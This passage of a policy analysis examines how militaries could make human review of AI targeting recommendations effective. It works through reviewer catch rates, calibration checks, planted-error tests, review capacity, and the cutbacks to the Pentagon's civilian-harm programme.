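An army that knows how often its recommendations are wrong can decide what share of wrong approvals it will accept, then use the reviewer formula to work out how good its reviewers have to be. The table assumes that reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the correct recommendations.

| Acceptable wrong share of approvals | Catch rate needed if 30% of recommendations are wrong | Catch rate needed if 10% are wrong |
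|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88% | 55% |
| 2% | 95% | 83% |
| 1% | 98% | 91% |

The Sydney passport officers had the real person in front of them and caught 86% of the false photographs, but even that rate falls just short of the easiest target in the middle column. Students who saw a computer's "same" label caught only 48% of the mismatches.

Better software makes the reviewers' job easier, as the last column shows. But people who rarely see errors tend to miss a larger share of them, so an army that improves its software has to measure the catch rate again.

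Bode (2026), who spoke at the UN's June exchanges on military AI, argued that simply having a human present does not guarantee human judgement or control.

### Evidence the software did not have

To cut the share of recommendations that are wrong from 30% to 5%, an approval has to multiply the odds that a recommendation is right by about 8. Cutting it to 1% requires a factor of about 42. A reviewer who rereads the software's own evidence will seldom achieve either.

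In its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed, among other things, that nobody should use a program's output as the only basis for judging whether an attack is lawful. It said users should cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence.

That is a good rule as long as the sources could not all be wrong for the same reason. In Takhar, one conversation with someone who knew Zabet Amanullah would have been more useful than another week of tracking his phone.

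If two independent sources each multiplied the odds that an identification is correct by 6.5, together they would multiply those odds by 42, enough to bring the share of wrong approvals down to 1%. With only one source, about 6% of approvals would be wrong. At the start of the war in Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly cut the number of human sources required to confirm Lavender's predictions from two to one, though nobody outside the army knows how strong those sources were.

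Independent evidence is hard to gather. Informants take years to recruit and may be killed if their neighbours find out, and an aircraft that watches one house cannot watch another. Each extra source will also fail to confirm some real fighters, whom the army will then spare.

### The original data and its date

Reviewers also need to see the basis for the software's conclusion. The ICRC wants screens that show how the program weighted its data and how current the data are, and that let users challenge a result. It adds that the screens should not overwhelm people with information. An officer who sees "military building, image from 2019" instead of just "military building" has a reason to ask for a newer picture.

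A reviewer who has a date knows where to look in the original material but still has to check what is there. That takes time, and some of the material may be in a language the officer does not speak.

Analysts' doubts often get lost as a file moves up the chain, partly because different offices use different words for them. In 2022 the Pentagon ordered its Joint Staff to standardise the terms that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, concluded that the Joint Staff's work might not achieve the order's purpose. The Joint Staff disputed this conclusion. The Inspector General also issued a separate advisory on targeting terminology in February 2026, but it is classified.

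Companies design most of these screens. At a 2026 summit on military AI, the UN's disarmament research institute and human rights office launched a framework for how such companies should behave (UNIDIR, 2026). The framework is voluntary, so a company can still sell an army a system that hides the age of its data.

### A check for each kind of error

In the earlier example, 10,000 recommendations included 1,000 men with the wrong role, 900 wrong phones and 1,215 outdated locations. Reviewers who caught every wrong role and every wrong phone, but only half of the outdated locations, would catch about 80% of all the errors. That is still short of 88%, and more work on the men's files would not close the gap.

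Identity and location therefore need separate checks, and the location check has to come last because its result goes out of date fastest. The army also has to find out who else is there, mainly to protect bystanders, but also because this can reveal a misidentification. For example, if children arrive every morning at a building identified as naval, that is good evidence that it is a school.

Automation can help with this. The ICRC suggests programs that track where civilians are, or that recognise the emblems of hospitals and other protected sites. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes two such projects. The center's staff designed a map layer about civilians for the Maven Smart System. They also built an AI assistant that answers questions about the civilian environment. In the army exercise Scarlet Dragon, a trial version cut the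 time staff spent validating such information by 97%.

At that rate, a two-hour check would take less than four minutes, so an army could run it on many more targets. But the annual report gives no figure for accuracy. If the assistant relies on the same outdated record as the target list, it will confirm the list's errors faster. An army could test the assistant on a few hundred sites whose use has changed and count how many of the changes it detects.

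### The power to refuse

A reviewer who finds an error also has to be able to stop the strike. Suppose each officer catches 88% of the wrong recommendations, but a commander who wants more targets can send a rejected name to a second officer, who judges it independently. The catch rate then drops to 77%, and a third review would lower it to 68%. If 30% of the recommendations were wrong, allowing a second review would raise the share of approvals that are wrong from 5% to 9%.

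A refusal should therefore stand until somebody produces new evidence. This rule preserves the higher catch rate, but it will sometimes protect a real fighter whom the first officer misjudged.

Reviewers also need to be able to delay a decision, even when commanders are in a hurry, as they reportedly were in Gaza and before the strike on Minab. An officer whose only choices are "approve" and "reject" may well approve a doubtful target, because rejecting it looks like letting an enemy go.

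The Pentagon had begun to train people to object. A *red team* is a group that challenges a plan independently of the people who made it, and the Pentagon's 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm assigned red teams to help prevent mistaken target identification. The Army reopened a school for them in 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals. These measures target mistakes like the one in Kabul. The inspector general does not say whether they reduced errors, and the Army has since stopped funding the red-team instructors.

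### Twenty seconds or two hours

One officer working at B.'s speed of 20 seconds a name could review the 37,000 people on Lavender's list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending two hours on each name would take 74,000 hours, or about 37 working years.

Two hours is within the range The Washington Post reported for vetting targets in Gaza, and it is not an excessive amount of time to look for independent evidence before deciding whether to kill someone. A second reviewer working separately would double the total review time.

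An army could hire more reviewers. It would need about 206, each working 60 hours a week, to finish the list in six weeks. At $200,000 a year per reviewer, the 37 working years would cost $7.4 million, which is small compared with the cost of a war. It would probably be harder to find 206 people who know the language and the area and can get new evidence.

An army could also limit its attacks to the number of targets its reviewers have time to check. Fifty reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend two hours on each case can handle 200 cases a day. If the software produces 300, the other 100 have to wait. Without such a limit, a commander can most easily clear the backlog by shortening the checks. The American campaign in Iran averaged about 340 targets a day, which at two hours each would have required about 85 reviewers working eight-hour days. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026)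 warns that such a pace can overwhelm an army's practical capacity to verify targets independently.

The ICRC recommends limiting how many attacks an autonomous weapon can carry out. For software that recommends targets, it asks armies only to consider "tactical patience", which may mean deliberately slowing down at certain points. A limit based on reviewers' hours would be stricter and easier to audit. Some lawful targets would not be attacked, but commanders could choose to skip the least important ones.

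More time does not help by itself. An operator with two hours and no new evidence will probably do little better than one with five minutes. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* observes that much of the legal discussion about verifying AI recommendations has focused on the operators, including how long they have and what biases they bring.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

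Census offices save time by sending only uncertain matches to clerks, and an army could do the same with targets. This depends on *calibration*, meaning that identifications scored 95 should be correct 95% of the time.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 recommendations, the software scores 7,000 at 95 and 3,000 at 50. The army approves the high-scoring recommendations automatically and has officers review the rest carefully. In that review, the officers catch 90% of the errors and wrongly reject 5% of the correct recommendations.

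| | If the scores are accurate | If "95" is really 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names among the high scores | 350 | 1,400 |
| Wrong names left among the low scores | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong share of all approvals | 6% | 18% |

The officers work equally well in both columns. In the second column, most of the errors are in cases that nobody reviews, so even perfect reviewers would leave 1,400 errors uncaught.

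Scores are likely to be too high in the cases that most need checking, such as merged records, matches in which one fact is counted twice, and old map entries that several reviewers have approved.

The Office for National Statistics guarded against this by sending clerks some of the highest-scoring pairs. An army could have reviewers check 300 random names from the automatic pile. If the scores were accurate, the reviewers would find about 15 errors. If a score of 95 really meant 80% accuracy, they would find about 60, and the army would know it could not skip reviewing the names in that pile. It would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the threshold or the data.

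### When waiting costs lives

The main objection to these requirements is that enemies keep fighting while officers check. A fighter who escapes during a review may kill somebody the next day.

Review can let many real fighters escape. Suppose 30% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and reviewers catch 88% of the errors but wrongly reject 5% of the correct recommendations. They will prevent 2,640 attacks on the wrong target and let 350 real fighters go. If each wrong attack would have killed one person, the review saves lives overall unless the escaped fighters go on to kill more than 7.5 people each. If the review is so slow that a quarter of the approved targets also get away, about 2,000 fighters escape and that threshold drops to about 1.4 deaths each. These figures leave out bystanders, whose deaths would count in favour of fewer strikes.

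In this example, delay does far more damage than wrongful rejections. An army can avoid much of that damage by doing the slow work early. It can check a man's role and his phone days before anyone tries to find him, leaving only his location and the people around him to check in the last few minutes. This approach would mostly have suited the suspected junior militants in Gaza, since the army was already waiting for them to go home. It would also have suited the building in Minab.

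Some targets have to be attacked quickly. *Fighting at Machine Speed*, an analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute of how AI might help the US Army hit enemy artillery that has just fired, points out that guns move quickly and may be gone by the time a shell lands. But the law always treats enemy artillery as a military objective, so reviewers don't have to investigate a gun's identity as they would a person's. They urgently need to check whether the gun is still there and who is nearby. Review time should therefore vary with the target, since spending two hours on every one would be as mistaken as spending 20 seconds.

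Rules can also cause delay without preventing any errors. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that policy restrictions limited decisions there more than a lack of intelligence did. His complaint is fair if a rule only adds another signature from someone who reads the same file.

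### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An army can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. Airport security services test their staff similarly by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The ICRC recommends testing how people are likely to use a targeting program, including whether they rely on it too much, and planted errors would measure any such overreliance.

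If a reviewer really catches only 90% of errors, the chance of catching 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. A reviewer who catches all 29 has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90%. Higher standards take longer tests:

| Catch rate to show | Planted errors needed with no misses | With one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 98% | 149 | 236 |

Suppose one case in 20 is a plant, and each officer handles four cases a day. One officer would need 145 working days to see 29 plants. A unit of 50 officers would see 29 in three days and 149 in about 15 days. But the unit's overall result could hide a few very poor reviewers. Individual passport officers varied widely in the face-matching tests.

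The planted errors have to resemble those that really occur, so they are best drawn from real mistakes, such as a phone that had passed to its owner's brother or a barracks that had become a clinic. A test full of easy cases, such as a woman's voice on a man's phone, would overstate how well a 20-second check works. Testing separately for wrong roles, phones, locations and buildings would take at least 29 planted errors of each kind, or 116 in all.

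The review also has to include some correct cases with known answers, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If a reviewer approves a planted target, the system must block it from reaching a pilot. This safeguard has to work every time, so it would be wise to begin with training exercises and old files.

If planted errors keep reviewers alert by making errors more common, reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors once the test ends. An army would then have to keep planting errors for as long as it relied on the test's result.

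The same test should apply to targets that analysts find without AI, since people make mistakes too. If software turns out to be wrong less often than analysts, that is a good reason to use it, unless it lists so many more targets that the total number of errors is no lower.

Some legal scholars distrust numbers in this area. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computer models may displace the judgement needed to decide whether civilian harm would be excessive. Planted errors can test whether an officer notices that a phone belongs to somebody else, but they can't test decisions about excessive harm, because those have no right answer to check against.

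### What a low refusal rate can show

To judge whether a low refusal rate is a sign of carelessness, the army needs to know how many recommendations are wrong. If 10% are wrong and officers refuse 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors, even if every refusal is justified. If 30% are wrong and officers still refuse 2%, they catch at most one in 15.

A high refusal rate, like the one in the European checks on air passengers, does not prove that a review works either, because officers who refused names at random could produce the same rate.

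### What strikes can teach reviewers

Planted errors test only for mistakes somebody has thought of. To find the others, an army has to investigate what happened after real strikes. It also needs to follow up on some of the people its reviewers rejected as targets, or it will not learn how many of them were fighters.

The two kinds of test are more useful together. Suppose reviewers catch 88% of planted errors, and investigators find that 5% of a random sample of strikes hit the wrong target. Those figures are consistent with about 30% of the recommendations being wrong. If the investigators find 15% instead, either nearly 60% of the recommendations are now wrong, or the reviewers catch only about 61% of real errors, far fewer than of planted ones. The army would then know that it had to recheck both the software and the planted errors.

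The ICRC proposes a prompt review after any action that involved such software, covering how reliable the program was and how people responded to it. If a review finds a serious problem, the army should be able to suspend the program until somebody has fixed and retested it.

Investigating every strike in a large war would be very difficult. The Department of War reports that an Institute for Defense Analyses study, commissioned by the Pentagon's civilian protection center, concluded that large-scale combat may require broad assessments instead of inquiries into each incident. Broad assessments can estimate how many civilians died, but they will not reveal whether a strike went wrong because of a wrong phone or an old map. Detailed inquiries into a random sample of strikes could reveal such causes with a manageable amount of work.

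American forces currently have little capacity to check reports of civilian casualties. The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties in May and said that the United States had no means to corroborate certain reports of strikes. His command therefore cannot use those reports to learn its error rate.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm offices

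The United States had been building much of what such a review needs. The 2022 plan set out 133 actions to finish by September 2025, including red teams, a shared database of civilian harm and specialists to advise commanders. Congress also required the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

Progress was slow even before the cuts. According to the inspector general, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. The Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge did not assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024.

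Then senior officials proposed to shrink or close the programme. Rose and Allam report that Hegseth polled commanders on three options, the mildest of which would have cut 65% of the staff. Nine commanders chose that option, and two refused all three. Central Command asked to keep its team of 16 and warned that losing it would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

Hegseth never announced a formal decision, but the programme lost funding and staff anyway. It shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and the center from about 40 to nine. Central Command, which had said it needed at least nine specialists to function, had one when the war with Iran began. The Army stopped funding the database, which had been due to open in October 2025. Officials told Turse that the center's remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the strike on Minab.

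The savings were small by military standards. The center had cost about $7 million a year and the entire programme about $80 million.

In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) reports that current and former officials said the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. Some of these officials had worked on the programme, and nobody had measured its effect on errors before the cuts. It is also unclear whether a full team would have noticed the school in Minab. But the programme's work included building a picture of civilian life around possible targets, the kind of evidence the old database lacked.

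In May 2026 the inspector general found that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes the finding more strongly, as one that the Pentagon is violating the policy and the law. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

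Colby had nevertheless proposed in April to rebuild the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported it. At the end of August, the Pentagon was still considering a partial restoration, according to Connecticut Public's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In September, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States would not send a delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had helped to found.

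Colby's proposal would let every regional command rebuild a team. But Colby's memo justified the 70 posts by the need to investigate civilian harm, report to Congress and pay those harmed. All of that happens after a strike, and Rose and Allam do not say how many of the 70 would check targets beforehand.
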